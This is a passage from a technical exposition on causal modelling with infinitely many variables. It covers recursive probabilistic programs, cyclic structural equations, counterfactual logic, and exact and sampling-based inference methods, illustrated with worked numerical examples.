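This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. To find the right one, we start from 0 and apply the equation repeatedly, as we did for the least fixed point. This gives 0, 0.4, 0.496, 0.548, 0.580 and so on. The value after n rounds is the probability that the run finishes with at most n levels of calls. These probabilities increase to a limit of 2/3, so the program stops with probability 2/3.

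The other third of the runs go on forever. If each call is supposed to return the number of calls it led to, including itself, the equations for these runs have no solution in the natural numbers, for the same reason as the chain that adds 1. The probabilities of the possible outputs therefore add to 2/3 instead of 1.

If a call makes two further calls with probability p and none otherwise, the run is certain to finish when p is at most 1/2 and finishes with probability (1 − p)/p when p is larger. An intervention that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the probability of finishing from 1 to 2/3, but someone who sees only finished runs could not detect the change. When p = 0.6, 40 percent of all runs consist of a single call, which is 60 percent of the runs that finish. When p = 0.4, every run finishes, and 60 percent consist of a single call. The proportions also match for finished runs of every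 other shape.

We could accept only programs that stop with probability 1, but Icard considers this too restrictive. In his race, the hare advances 1/4 × 4 = 1 place per turn on average, the same speed as the tortoise, and it catches up with probability 1. If the tortoise were slightly faster, there would be a positive probability that the hare never caught up. The rule would accept the first program and reject the second, although in practice they are almost impossible to tell apart.

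### Specifying the outcomes directly

Peters and Halpern's generalized structural-equations model lists the possible outcomes for each setting of the noise and each allowed intervention, without requiring that they come from equations. There may be one outcome, several or none. They require only that a variable set to a value by an intervention has that value in every outcome.

This lets a modeller stipulate the outcomes for the whispering queue. The modeller could specify that all the variables are 0 if nobody intervenes, and that do(X_5 = 1) makes X_1 to X_5 equal to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. For the factorial, the modeller could list the result as 24 for n = 4 and "error" for n = −1.

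The framework can also describe situations that equations with the same variables cannot. In one of Peters and Halpern's examples, Suzy plays a game with two shells, and shell 1 hides a dollar. She turns over one shell, then the house turns over the other, and she wins the dollar if she chose shell 1. Both shells end up turned over either way, so no equation can compute her winnings from the state of the shells. A generalized model lists a gain of one dollar for the intervention on shell 1 and no gain for the intervention on shell 2. Equations would work if the model had a variable for Suzy's choice, but Peters and Halpern find this redundant because the intervention already specifies her choice.

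The main reason for giving up structural equations is continuous time. If a system's state at each moment depends on its states at earlier moments, the dependence has no first step, because there is always another moment between any two. The recursive model of a patient's blood sugar avoided this by moving forward in steps of a tenth of a time unit. Its states have a time map, but the modeller has to choose a step size for each system and check that the results don't depend on it. In a generalized model, except when someone intervenes, the outcomes are the solutions of the differential equations that describe the system's rate of change.

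Peters and Halpern demonstrate this on an electrical circuit with a capacitor that breaks if its charge exceeds 6. With their settings, the charge at time t is 4 − 4 cos(t/2), which passes 6 shortly after time 4. Grounding the capacitor at time 4 sets the charge to 0 but doesn't stop the current, and the charge later climbs to about 9.4, higher than the 8 it would have reached without the intervention. Setting the current to 0 at time 4 keeps the capacitor from breaking, because the charge is then about 5.7 and never rises further. In this circuit, every intervention of this kind has exactly one outcome.

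Differential equations don't always have solutions. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. It is 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and it grows without bound as time approaches 1. Peters and Halpern's method solves the equations separately for each stretch of time between interventions and reports "No solution" if a stretch has none. They also describe a version that assigns the value "error" from the beginning of such a stretch. If the next intervention is at time 2, this version assigns "error" from time 0 on, which discards the values before time 1 even though the equation determines them. Icard's rule for programs that never stop also discards values that we could have kept.

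A model is sometimes meant to have several outcomes. Another of their examples is a thermostat in a room that starts at 20 degrees and cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time. The heater may switch on once the temperature is below 19 degrees and must switch on by the time it reaches 18 degrees. It can therefore switch on at any time between 10 and 20, and the model has an outcome for each of these times.

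*Reasoning about Causal Models with Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) gives separate axioms for having at least one outcome, having at most one, and being acyclic. None of these follows from the others, whereas for a finite set of equations, the absence of cycles guarantees exactly one outcome.

The number of outcomes affects which conditional sentences are true. In Halpern and Peters's logic, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in every outcome of making A true. If there are no outcomes, "B would be true" and "B would be false" both hold. For Icard's programs, both are false in that case, because each requires the program to stop with the stated value of B. In the whispering queue, which has two outcomes, neither "X_1 would be 0" nor "X_1 would be 1" holds.

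Two models with infinitely many outcomes can also differ in ways that no finite statement expresses. Halpern and Peters compare two models that have no interventions and an infinite sequence of variables, each 0 or 1. The outcomes are all the sequences with finitely many 0s in one model, and all the sequences with finitely many 1s in the other. The models have no outcome in common, but any combination of values for finitely many variables occurs in both, so every sentence of the logic has the same truth value in both.

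*A Unifying Framework for Causal Modeling with Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2025) describes generalized models as, in a natural sense, the most expressive generalization of structural equations. However, these models no longer come with a causal diagram, so methods that derive results from its arrows don't apply. They also list outcomes without giving a procedure for finding them. For a recursive program, we can still look for the outcome by running the changed program and waiting for it to stop. If it never stops, waiting alone won't tell us that the outcome is "undefined".

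## Cyclic dependence, and where programs and equations disagree

In a cycle, a variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, whereas an infinite regress never returns to the same variable. For example, the price of a product depends on how much people buy, which in turn depends on the price. Even a model with a single variable can fail to have a unique solution if it contains a cycle, and a program with a cycle can give a different answer from the equations that seem to describe it.

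### A variable that depends on itself

The simplest cycles are equations with x on both sides:

| Equation | Possible values of x | Solutions | Repeated updating from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 − x | 0 or 1 | none | 0, 1, 0, 1, ... |
| x = x | 0 or 1 | 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... |
| x = x/2 + 1 | any number | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... |

Repeated updating means choosing a starting value, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next x. For x = x/2 + 1, the distance from 2 halves in every round, so the values approach 2 but never reach it. Lazy evaluation never returns a value for any of the three equations, because computing x requires computing x first. Algebra gives x = 2 as the solution to x = x/2 + 1, but a program that only evaluates right-hand sides can't find it.

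Giving each request for x its own call turns the cycle into an infinite chain of equations, which can have different solutions from the original. If x can only be 0 or 1, the equation x = 1 − x has no solution, but the chain x_0 = 1 − x_1, x_1 = 1 − x_2 and so on has two, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The chain for x = x/2 + 1 has infinitely many solutions, because x_0 can be any number. If x_0 is 3, the next values are 4, 6 and 10. Only the solution in which every value is 2 is bounded.

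Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, draw an arrow from a variable to itself only if its equation fails to determine it from the other variables and the noise. The equation x = x gets such an arrow. The equation x = x/2 + 1 doesn't, because its only solution is 2, and they treat it as equivalent to the equation x = 2. But as a program, x = x/2 + 1 never returns, while x = 2 returns immediately.

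### A cycle that is only apparent

Ann and Ben are choosing between two restaurants, 0 and 1. If a switch s is on, Ann chooses restaurant 1 and Ben follows her. If s is off, Ben chooses restaurant 0 and Ann follows him.

```
a = (s ? 1 : b)     # Ann's restaurant
b = (s ? a : 0)     # Ben's restaurant
```

An ordinary diagram of these equations has an arrow from a to b and another from b to a, but no run uses both. If s is 1, then a is 1 whatever b is, and b copies a. If s is 0, then b is 0 whatever a is, and a copies b. Both variables therefore equal s, and lazy evaluation finds their values. Setting a or b to a constant also causes no problem, because it can only break the cycle.

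A time map numbers the variables so that every cause has a smaller number than its effect. This model has no time map, because a and b would each need a larger number than the other. Requiring a time map would therefore rule out this model, even though it has exactly one solution for each value of s.

The cycle is harmless only because Ann and Ben use the same switch. Suppose Ben has his own switch t, which normally copies s, so that b = (t ? a : 0). If someone sets t to 1 on a day when s is 0, each of them follows the other. The equations are then a = b and b = a, and they don't determine which restaurant the two end up in.

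Interventions can also remove a solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example that, without its noise, comes to

```
x = y
y = x + z
z = −x
```

The only solution is 0 for all three variables. Under do(z = 1), the equations require both x = y and y = x + 1, which is impossible. Without the intervention, z depends on x, and this feedback makes the equations for x and y compatible. If we also set y to 1, the model has a solution again, with x = 1. With the noise included, the model without interventions has a unique solution for every value of the noise, but under do(z = 1) it has a solution only if two noise terms add up to −1, which has probability 0.

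A model with a unique solution before an intervention may therefore not have one afterwards. Finite acyclic models don't have this problem, because setting variables to constants only removes arrows.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy is to index the variables by time. The equation x = 1 − x then becomes x_(t+1) = 1 − x_t, which describes a light that blinks on and off. According to Bongers and colleagues, the processes behind cyclic models are acyclic over time, and cycles appear when a modeller approximates such a process or describes only its resting state.

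Indexing by time requires starting values, a step length and an update order, none of which the cyclic equations specify. Suppose Ann starts at restaurant 0 and Ben at restaurant 1, and each goes to where the other is. If they move simultaneously, they swap places forever. If Ann moves first, they both end up at 1, and if Ben moves first, they both end up at 0. In a time-indexed model, an intervention also needs a start time and an end time.

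A modeller who lacks this information may prefer to read the equations as describing an equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes. Suppose two shops each charge 5 plus half of the other's price, so p = q/2 + 5 and q = p/2 + 5. In equilibrium both charge 10. If a law fixes q at 20, then p becomes 15. This assumes that the prices settle, and that the law lasts long enough for them to settle again.

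Equations with the same solution can differ in whether the system settles. Both x = x/2 + 1 and x = 2x − 2 have the unique solution 2. Starting from 3, repeated updating with the first equation approaches 2, while the second gives 4, 6, 10 and so on. Bongers and colleagues' definition makes both equivalent to x = 2, so it discards this difference. Ibeling and Icard (2019) exclude cyclic equations for a related reason. They accept that such equations may describe an equilibrium, but point out that a step-by-step process that generates the data cannot always reproduce this interpretation.

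Another approach allows cycles but requires unique solutions. Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if, for every group of variables, the equations for that group have exactly one solution given any values of the variables outside the group and almost any values of the noise. A simple model still has a unique solution after any intervention that sets variables to constants, because the untouched variables keep their equations and form one of these groups.

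The two shops form a simple model, and so do Ann and Ben with a shared switch. Ann and Ben with separate switches don't, because the group of a and b has two solutions when s is 0 and t is 1. The model with x, y and z isn't simple either, because it fails the condition on the group of x and y. All finite acyclic models are simple, and simple models keep most of the advantages of finite acyclic ones. For example, they give definite probabilities for counterfactuals, and a modeller can remove variables without changing the predictions for the rest.

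The number of groups to check doubles with every added variable, although for linear equations each check is a standard matrix test. The definitions also assume a finite list of variables, so they do not cover a fully unrolled recursive program. A guarantee that a solution exists doesn't provide a way to compute it.

When two agents model each other, the modeller can limit how deep the modelling goes. Suppose Ann wants to eat where Ben eats, while Ben wants to avoid her, so a = b and b = 1 − a. These equations have no solution. If Ann predicts Ben by simulating him, and the simulated Ben predicts Ann by simulating her, the program never stops. We can give each call a number k for the remaining depth and let the calls with k = 0 return 0:

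```
a_k = b_(k−1)
b_k = 1 − a_(k−1)
```

| Depth k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The depth k is a time map, so every entry has a definite value. But Ann's choice depends on the depth limit. She goes to restaurant 1 at depths 2 and 3 and to restaurant 0 at depths 4 and 5. If both have depth 3, Ann is also wrong about Ben. She predicts that he will go to restaurant 1, as he would at depth 2, but he goes to restaurant 0.

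For the two shops, the same method gives prices of 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375 as the recursion limit rises, so the choice of limit soon makes little difference. A modeller can try several limits and see whether the answer settles. If it doesn't, the choice of limit and of the default value used when recursion reaches it is a substantive claim about how these agents reason.

### Bea, Cam and the composition rule

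Equations describe a final state in which they are all true. A program is a series of steps, and an early step may use a value that a later step changes. Icard illustrates the difference with two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other were already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is on the way and, if not, gets ready and goes without looking again.

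The variables are A (Alf is in trouble), B and C (Bea and Cam go to help), and D and E (Bea and Cam intend to help). All start at 0.

```
if A and not C:  D := 1     # Bea looks for Cam
if A and not B:  E := 1     # Cam looks for Bea
B := D                      # Bea goes if she intends to
C := E                      # Cam does the same
```

Here is what happens under two interventions:

| Line | do(A = 1) | do(A = 1, B = 1) |
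|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 |
| 2 | B is 0, so E becomes 1 | B is 1, so E stays 0 |
| 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

The program makes two counterfactuals true. If Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would go, and if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go. Icard thinks both are intuitively true of the story.

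Together they break the composition rule, also known as cautious monotonicity. The rule states that if making A true would make both B and C true, then making A and B true would also make C true. Structural equations obey this rule when their solutions are unique. In the solution under do(A = 1), B and C are both 1. Setting B to 1 as well replaces only B's equation, and this solution already satisfies the new one. It is therefore still a solution, and since there is only one, C must be 1.

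Icard presents the rule as clearly valid for structural equations, but it needs a qualification in cyclic models with several solutions. Suppose the equations are C = C and B = 1 if C = 1, with B = 1 − B otherwise. If C were 0, B would have to equal 1 − B, which is impossible, so the only solution is B = C = 1. Under do(B = 1), however, C can be either 0 or 1. The original solution remains, as the argument requires, but there is now a second solution with C = 0.

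To draw the program's diagram, Icard counts one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while every other variable stays fixed. This gives arrows from A and C to D, from A and B to E, from D to B, and from E to C. The diagram contains the cycle B → E → C → D → B, because whether Bea goes can affect whether Cam goes, and vice versa.

We can also turn the program into equations by reading each line as a permanent rule:

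```
D = A and not C
E = A and not B
B = D
C = E
```

Under do(A = 1), the equations reduce to B = not C and C = not B. They have two solutions, one in which only Bea goes and one in which only Cam goes. In the program both go, which is not a solution. When the program ends, D and C are both 1, because line 1 used C's value from before line 4 changed it.

### Is the disagreement only about time?

The conflict disappears if we use separate variables for the moment when the neighbours look and for the end of the story. If Bea is already on her way when Cam looks, Cam stays at home, but if she only ends up going, Cam may go too. "Bea were going to help" could mean either supposition.

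Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, admit that the example depends on this ambiguity, but think it too strict to require every model to specify its timing. They add that we may not know a program's internal order at all. For example, an image generator asked for a cityscape might produce a picture with clouds and a blue sky, but produce no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

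The image example is weaker than the one about Bea and Cam because it violates the composition rule only if we treat adding "with a blue sky" to the request as an intervention on the sky. The added words change the program's input, whereas an intervention would fix the sky in the output while the program draws the rest.

Timing is also not the only way in which programs can break the rule. Ibeling and Icard show that a program can find out whether someone is holding a variable fixed:

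```
old  := X
X    := not X
held := (X = old)
X    := not X
```

The program flips X and then flips it back. The variable `held` is false if X changed and true if an intervention blocked the change. A program can use this test to respond to an intervention in any way. For example, it could set Y to 1 when X is free and to 0 when an intervention holds X at the value it already had. No set of equations with a unique solution can behave like this, because replacing X's equation with the value X already has in the solution leaves the solution unchanged.

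Ibeling and Icard use such tests to show that few principles hold for all programs. Given any finite list of conditional claims consistent with a few basic axioms, they build a program that checks which variables are held fixed and then produces what the list requires. The composition rule does not follow from those axioms, so some programs break it. Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors made a similar observation about neural networks in 1991. They found that some standard principles fail for conditionals about networks in which some units stay fixed.

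### When a program and a set of equations agree

In 2018, *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* listed finding classes of programs that obey the composition rule as an important direction for future work. Ibeling and Icard found such a class the following year and proved that it matches a class of structural equations.

The equations must have a time map, and a single computer program must be able to compute any variable's time number, as well as its value given the values of the others. An equation may depend on infinitely many variables, but for any particular assignment the computation must finish, so the program reads only finitely many of them.

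The simulation program has to be deterministic once the random choices are given, and it may write each variable only once. It must also meet three further conditions:

- It is functional, which means that holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
- It is monotone, which means that it has a computable time map in which every variable has a smaller number than the variables it influences.
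- It has a solution under every computable intervention, which means that it eventually gives every variable a value, even if it never stops.

The theorem states that every model of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind with the same solution under every computable intervention. The proof gives a construction in each direction.

To turn equations into a program, we write a routine that computes one variable and run it on each variable in turn. If the variable already has a value, the routine stops. Otherwise it evaluates the variable's equation. When the evaluation reads another variable that has no value yet, the routine calls itself on that variable if its time number is smaller than the current variable's. If the number isn't smaller, the routine supplies an arbitrary value, because the equation's result can't depend on it. The time number falls with every nested call, so each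 chain of calls ends.

When the factorial's calls are named by argument, computing f(5) requires f(4), which requires f(3), and so on down to f(0). Under do(f(3) = 11), f(3) is already set, so the routine stops there and returns 220 for f(5), as before.

To turn a program into equations, we need a rule for each variable X. Given values for all the other variables, the rule holds them at those values, runs the program until it writes a value to X, and returns that value. Suppose the program's own solution is v. Because the program is functional, holding every other variable at its value in v changes nothing, so the rule returns X's value in v. Therefore v satisfies every equation, and the time map ensures that it is the only solution.

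Applying this construction to Bea and Cam shows why the conditions are necessary. If we hold A, B, C and E fixed and run the program, D comes out as "A and not C". We get the other three equations in the same way, and the result is the cyclic model in which only one neighbour helps. Writing each variable only once would not prevent this. If the program treated "not yet written" as "not going", it could write each variable once and both neighbours would still go. This version would not be functional, because holding B at 1, the value it would have reached anyway, keeps Cam at home. It would not be monotone either, because Bea and Cam influence each other.

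A program can fail the conditions and still agree with its equations. Ann and Ben's program with a shared switch has no time map, but it gives the same answer as the equations under every intervention that sets variables to constants. A program that picks a number at random and returns its factorial has no time map either. The theorem guarantees agreement for a large class of programs, including ordinary Bayesian networks and the radar model with an unknown number of aircraft.

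Within that class, a modeller can write a program and reason about it as a set of equations. But the theorem compares two descriptions of a model, and both can be wrong about the world. In the first example, the program that draws Cheryl's banana before her deficiency would meet the conditions, although it is wrong about what happens if someone makes her eat a banana. Ibeling and Icard therefore describe their conditions as what a program needs to be a candidate for a causal model.

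They also consider programs that crash under some interventions. If equations may leave some values undefined, every set of equations still has a matching program, but some programs that crash have no matching equations.

### The axioms for infinite models

Ibeling and Icard also list the principles that govern conditional claims in these models. They restrict the variables to 0 and 1 for simplicity, and each "if" part sets finitely many variables. Besides ordinary logic, the principles are:

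- Effectiveness: if A were made true, A would be true.
- Closure: whatever follows logically from things that would be true would also be true.
- Unique outcome: for any intervention and any statement B, exactly one of "B would be true" and "B would be false" holds.
- Composition, as defined above.
- Recursiveness: no chain in which each variable influences the next leads back to where it started.

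Effectiveness, closure and unique outcome already hold for every deterministic program that always stops, including Bea and Cam's. Adding composition and recursiveness gives a complete system, in which one can derive exactly the claims of this kind that are true in every model of the class.

The list matters in practice because it contains every principle about counterfactuals that an algorithm by Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl relies on. The algorithm determines which causal questions can be answered from observational data. Ibeling and Icard conclude that this overlap lends at least some support to treating such programs as causal models in the full sense. The algorithm may still not apply to a given program, because existing methods of this kind make assumptions about the noise that the program may not satisfy, for example that each noise variable affects only two other variables.

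"X influences Y" means that, with some other variables held fixed, changing X changes Y. One can write this out as a long list of possible cases in a finite model, but the list never ends in an infinite one, so influence needs its own symbol and axioms.

Influence doesn't always carry over from one link of a chain to the next. For example, an airlock may have an outer door, an inner door, and a switch that opens one and closes the other. Outside air can affect the chamber when the outer door is open, and chamber air can affect the cabin when the inner door is open. But outside air never reaches the cabin, because the doors are never open together.

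Ibeling and Icard show that influence does carry over if each variable depends only on variables exactly one time step earlier. In the airlock, the inner door would then need its own copy of the switch's position from one step earlier, and an intervention on that copy could open both doors at once.

### What no procedure can decide

We may be unable to determine which arrows a program's diagram has, even when we know the program's full text. For example, a program could read a number X and write Y = 1 if X is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and Y = 0 otherwise. This program stops for every X, but X is a direct cause of Y only if the conjecture is false. Computers have checked the numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, and no finite search could rule one out.

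Icard proves the general result in the same way. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first on X and stores the result in Y. There is an arrow from X to Y exactly when the first program's output depends on its input, and no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The question is only semi-decidable, because a search can confirm that an arrow exists but cannot always confirm that one is missing. Missing arrows carry most of a diagram's information. Icard also proves that if a computer can list a diagram's arrows one after another, some program has exactly that diagram, even if the diagram has cycles.

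A computer can always determine whether a finite set of conditional claims is consistent, meaning that some model makes them all true. In the worst case, this is about as hard as the same problem for formulas of ordinary logic. Only finitely many variables occur in the claims, so it is enough to look for a suitable order and suitable values for those variables. Testing the claims on a particular program is harder, and in general undecidable, because the program may never stop.

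Infinite sets of claims are harder still, because such a set can be impossible to satisfy even when every finite part of it can be satisfied, as in the endless whispering queue. The logic is therefore not compact, so its axioms are complete only for arguments with finitely many premises.

Ibeling and Icard's 2018 paper gives a different example, which works even without a time map. It uses a function f from numbers to numbers that no computer program can calculate. For every n, the example includes the claim that switching on X_n would switch on X_f(n) and nothing else. A program can satisfy any finite set of these claims by storing the relevant values of f in a table. But no program can satisfy them all, because we could then calculate f(n) by switching on X_n and seeing which other variable came on.

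## Computing answers without building the whole diagram

A program of a few lines can take a very long time to answer a question. Computing fib(30) without storing any results takes 2,692,537 calls. Random choices add to the work, because a probability depends on every possible run of the program. Observations add more, because we have to find the runs that fit them.

### Lazy evaluation and stored results

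Lazy evaluation skips every variable that doesn't affect the answer. For the factorial of 4, it computes only 15 of the infinitely many variables. It must still compute all the variables that affect the answer, so it never finishes on the whispering queue, where each person repeats the message from the person behind.

It also repeats work unless the computer stores the result of each call, which brings fib(30) down to 31 calls. But stored results can go out of date. Suppose the computer has stored 24 for f(4), the factorial of 4, and someone then sets f(3) to 11. If the computer uses the stored f(4), it returns 120 for f(5) instead of 220. After an intervention, it has to discard every stored result that depended on the changed variable. In a program with random choices, storing results also makes repeated calls share one random draw instead of each making its own, as in the coin-flipping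 Fibonacci program.

### Sampling

Forward sampling means running the program many times and counting the results. For an intervention, we change the program first. If we simulate 1,000 mornings on which Cheryl has to eat a banana, the share with a migraine will usually be within 3 percentage points of the true 26 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The size of the full diagram doesn't matter, because each run computes only the variables it needs.

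The method fails if a run may never stop. When each call makes two further calls with probability 0.6, one run in three goes on forever, so a sampler soon gets stuck. We can impose a time limit, but then we don't know what the unfinished runs would have returned.

Rejection sampling handles observations by discarding every run that doesn't match them. Of Cheryl's 1,000 mornings, it keeps the 260 with a banana. When the observation is improbable, it wastes most of its runs. If we observe 20 independent coin flips, only about one run in a million matches them all. An exact measurement of a continuous quantity has probability 0, so no run would match it.

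Importance sampling instead fixes the observed variable at its observed value and weights each run by the probability that the program would have produced that value by itself. With Cheryl's banana fixed, the 200 deficient mornings get a weight of 0.9 each and the other 800 get 0.1 each, for a total of 260. The mornings with a migraine have a total weight of 170, so the answer is again 65 percent, and we haven't discarded any runs. Without the weights, the same runs give 26 percent, which is the answer for do(B = 1). The method works badly when a few runs have nearly all the weight.

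Milch and colleagues use this kind of weighting for their infinite diagrams with labeled arrows. They give conditions under which such a diagram determines a single probability distribution, even if it has cycles. Under the same conditions, each weighted run finishes in finite time.

Metropolis-Hastings, a standard method in probabilistic languages, starts from one run that fits the observations and repeatedly proposes changes to its random choices. It accepts or rejects each change using a rule that makes it visit the possible runs in proportion to their probabilities. It can also get stuck. If we observe only that two coins landed the same way, and the method changes one coin at a time, it can't get from two heads to two tails, because changing either coin makes them differ, which contradicts the observation.

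In OmegaC, a run that contradicts the observations formally has the value "undefined", which amounts to rejection sampling. According to *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, the implementation uses a more efficient method that scores each run between 0 and 1 by how closely it matches the observations, instead of applying a yes-or-no test. In the car-crash example, hardly any simulated image would match the video frame exactly, but many could come close.

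### Solving for the probabilities

Exact methods avoid sampling error. One such method stores the probability distribution of each call's result instead of a single value. In the Fibonacci program where every call to fib(1) flips its own coin, fib(2) is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and fib(3) is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Combining these two distributions gives the one for fib(4), and later values follow the same way. Calls with the same argument share one stored distribution, but their coins are still separate.

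Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, point out that this fails when a call can lead to another call with the same arguments. In the dice game, for example, a player who doesn't roll a 6 starts again, so computing the distribution of the payoff requires already having it. Their solution is to write the dependence as an equation. If p is the probability of receiving 5, then

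p = 1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × p,

which gives p = 1/6.

The algorithm explores the program's possible runs, assigns one set of unknown probabilities to each distinct call, and collects the equations that link these unknowns. It then groups the equations that depend on each other and solves the groups in order, so that each group uses only its own unknowns and the probabilities already computed for earlier groups.

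Conditioning can be handled the same way, because rejection sampling is also a recursive program. It runs the model once and calls itself again if the result doesn't match the observation. In Cheryl's case, 17 percent of mornings have both a banana and a migraine, and 74 percent have no banana. The probability p of a migraine given a banana therefore satisfies p = 0.17 + 0.74p, so p = 0.17/0.26, or about 65 percent. The rejection program takes longer to run when the observation is less probable, but solving the equation doesn't take longer.

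In one of Stuhlmüller and Goodman's tests, two teams of two people play tug-of-war twice, and each team wins once. The task is to infer how strong the players on the first team are. Their algorithm gave the exact answer in about 6 seconds. A sampler that moved from run to run did not switch easily between different explanations, and rejection sampling kept too few runs for a good estimate. In a model of how listeners interpret speakers, the algorithm's running time grew linearly with the depth of the reasoning, while the expected time for the sampling methods grows exponentially.

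They also tried a puzzle about islanders who can't see their own eye colour and must leave if they work it out. Every day, each islander reasons about what all the others were thinking the day before. Islanders with the same eye colour do the same calculation on any given day, so the algorithm does it only once for all of them. Even so, exact answers were feasible only for small populations, such as four islanders.

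The algorithm requires discrete values. It also never finishes collecting equations if the program can make infinitely many different calls, as the factorial does when it starts from −1. *Toward General Analysis of Recursive Probability Models* notes that inference for recursive models is undecidable in general, so no exact method can cover every program.

An earlier paper, Pfeffer and Koller's *Semantics and Inference for Recursive Probability Models* (2000), proposed a language for models in which a variable may depend on infinitely many others, as long as a finite description covers them. For instance, a person's genes depend on their parents' genes, which depend on the grandparents' genes, and so on. The paper defined the language mathematically and gave an inference algorithm that exploits the structure of the model. Pfeffer's later language IBAL computes exact probabilities, but only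 if finitely many computations could have produced the observations. This excludes the dice game, where a payoff of 5 can follow any number of restarts.

### Stopping at a fixed depth

A simple way to deal with an infinite diagram is to cut it off at some depth and work out how much the missing part could matter. Suppose that each person in the whispering queue passes on the wrong bit with probability 0.1. We want the probability that the bit at the front, X_0, is 1. If we cut the queue k places back, X_k could be 0 or 1, and

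P(X_0 = 1) = 1/2 + 0.8^k / 2 if X_k = 1,
P(X_0 = 1) = 1/2 − 0.8^k / 2 if X_k = 0.

The difference between the two cases is 0.8^k. With one step, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and each further step multiplies the difference by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A queue without errors behaves quite differently:

| Steps back (k) | Influence of X_k | Bounds on P(X_0 = 1) | Bounds without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
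| 1 | 0.8 | 0.100 to 0.900 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.336 to 0.664 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.494 to 0.506 | 0 to 1 |

With a high enough error rate, cutting the queue at 20 steps changes the answer by less than one percentage point. With an error rate of 1 percent, each additional step reduces the difference by only 2 percent, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 220 steps. Without errors, X_0 always equals X_k, so truncation is unsafe at any length.

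These bounds assume that the distant bit is independent of the errors between it and the front. The noisy queue doesn't have a unique solution, because for any fixed pattern of errors, flipping every bit in one solution gives another. The probability of X_0 can therefore be definite even though the equations don't determine its value.

*Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming* (Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm that computes such bounds automatically. It unrolls the program to a chosen depth and gives everything below that depth the value *, meaning "unknown". The paper's running example is a program that builds a list one letter at a time. Before each letter, the program has a 50 percent chance of stopping. If it continues, it adds an "a" with probability 0.6 or a "b" with probability 0.4. After one step, the list definitely contains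 a "b" with probability 0.2, definitely doesn't with probability 0.5, and is undecided with probability 0.3. The probability of a "b" is therefore between 0.2 and 0.5. After two steps it is between 0.26 and 0.35, and after three between 0.278 and 0.305. The exact answer is 2/7 (about 0.286).

They prove that unrolling further never makes the bounds worse, provided the calculation on the unrolled part is exact and the extra depth adds no new observations. But the bounds don't always converge. They give the example of a chain of exact copies, like the queue without errors.

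Their rules would also give bounds of 0 and 1 for the noisy queue if the program first read the previous bit and then reversed it with probability 0.1, because a calculation that uses * as an input returns *. We can avoid this by rewriting the noise so that, with probability 0.2, each person ignores the message and flips a fair coin, and otherwise passes the message on correctly. The bit still changes with probability 0.1, but at each person there is now a 20 percent chance that the program doesn't need to look further back, so the algorithm can find the bounds in the table. Lazy evaluation, which would never finish on the first version, finishes after five people on average.

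The two versions have different counterfactuals, as the two equations for Cheryl's migraine did. In a run that has already happened, reversing the bit 20 places back would have reversed X_0 with certainty in the first version, but with probability 0.012 in the second. Truncation can therefore be unsafe for questions about a particular run even when the average influence is small.

Pfeffer and colleagues tested their method on an object that moves up and down among 15 positions and gives off a noisy signal. They asked which end it would reach first, given its first ten signals. The number of steps this takes isn't known in advance. At depth 40, the bounds were 0.0072 apart after less than a second of computing. A sampler was still off by 0.047 after about an hour, and importance sampling never finished. In a second test, on a random grammar that can produce infinitely long sentences, Metropolis-Hastings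 gave an estimate well outside the bounds and eventually ran out of memory. Pfeffer and colleagues chose both models, which were small, but the results illustrate how badly samplers can do on programs that may not stop.

### Languages for causal questions

A language for causal questions has to combine one of these methods with interventions. The general-purpose probabilistic languages Pyro and Anglican have operators that resemble Pearl's *do* operator. Pyro users have computed counterfactuals by carrying out Pearl's three steps manually, using samples for the abduction. MultiVerse also follows the three steps and uses importance sampling for the abduction.

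In OmegaC, conditioning or intervening on a random variable gives another random variable, which the user can condition or intervene on in turn, as in the blood sugar query about food at an unknown time. The drawback is that OmegaC depends on lazy evaluation, so its implementation in Julia, which isn't lazy, is less flexible.

The declared intervention points of Wang and colleagues and Román's translation from data and a diagram offer less freedom in exchange for clearer guarantees.

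### Updating and choosing locally

Wentworth and Lorell are interested in much larger models, which represent everything an agent knows about its world. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, they propose updating such a model by message passing, which revises one variable at a time using only numbers from its neighbours in the diagram. For instance, when we see Cheryl's banana, the message to K consists of the probabilities of a banana with and without a deficiency, 0.9 and 0.1. This raises the probability of a deficiency from 0.2 to 0.69. A second message, from K to M, then raises the probability of a migraine from 0.26 to 0.65.

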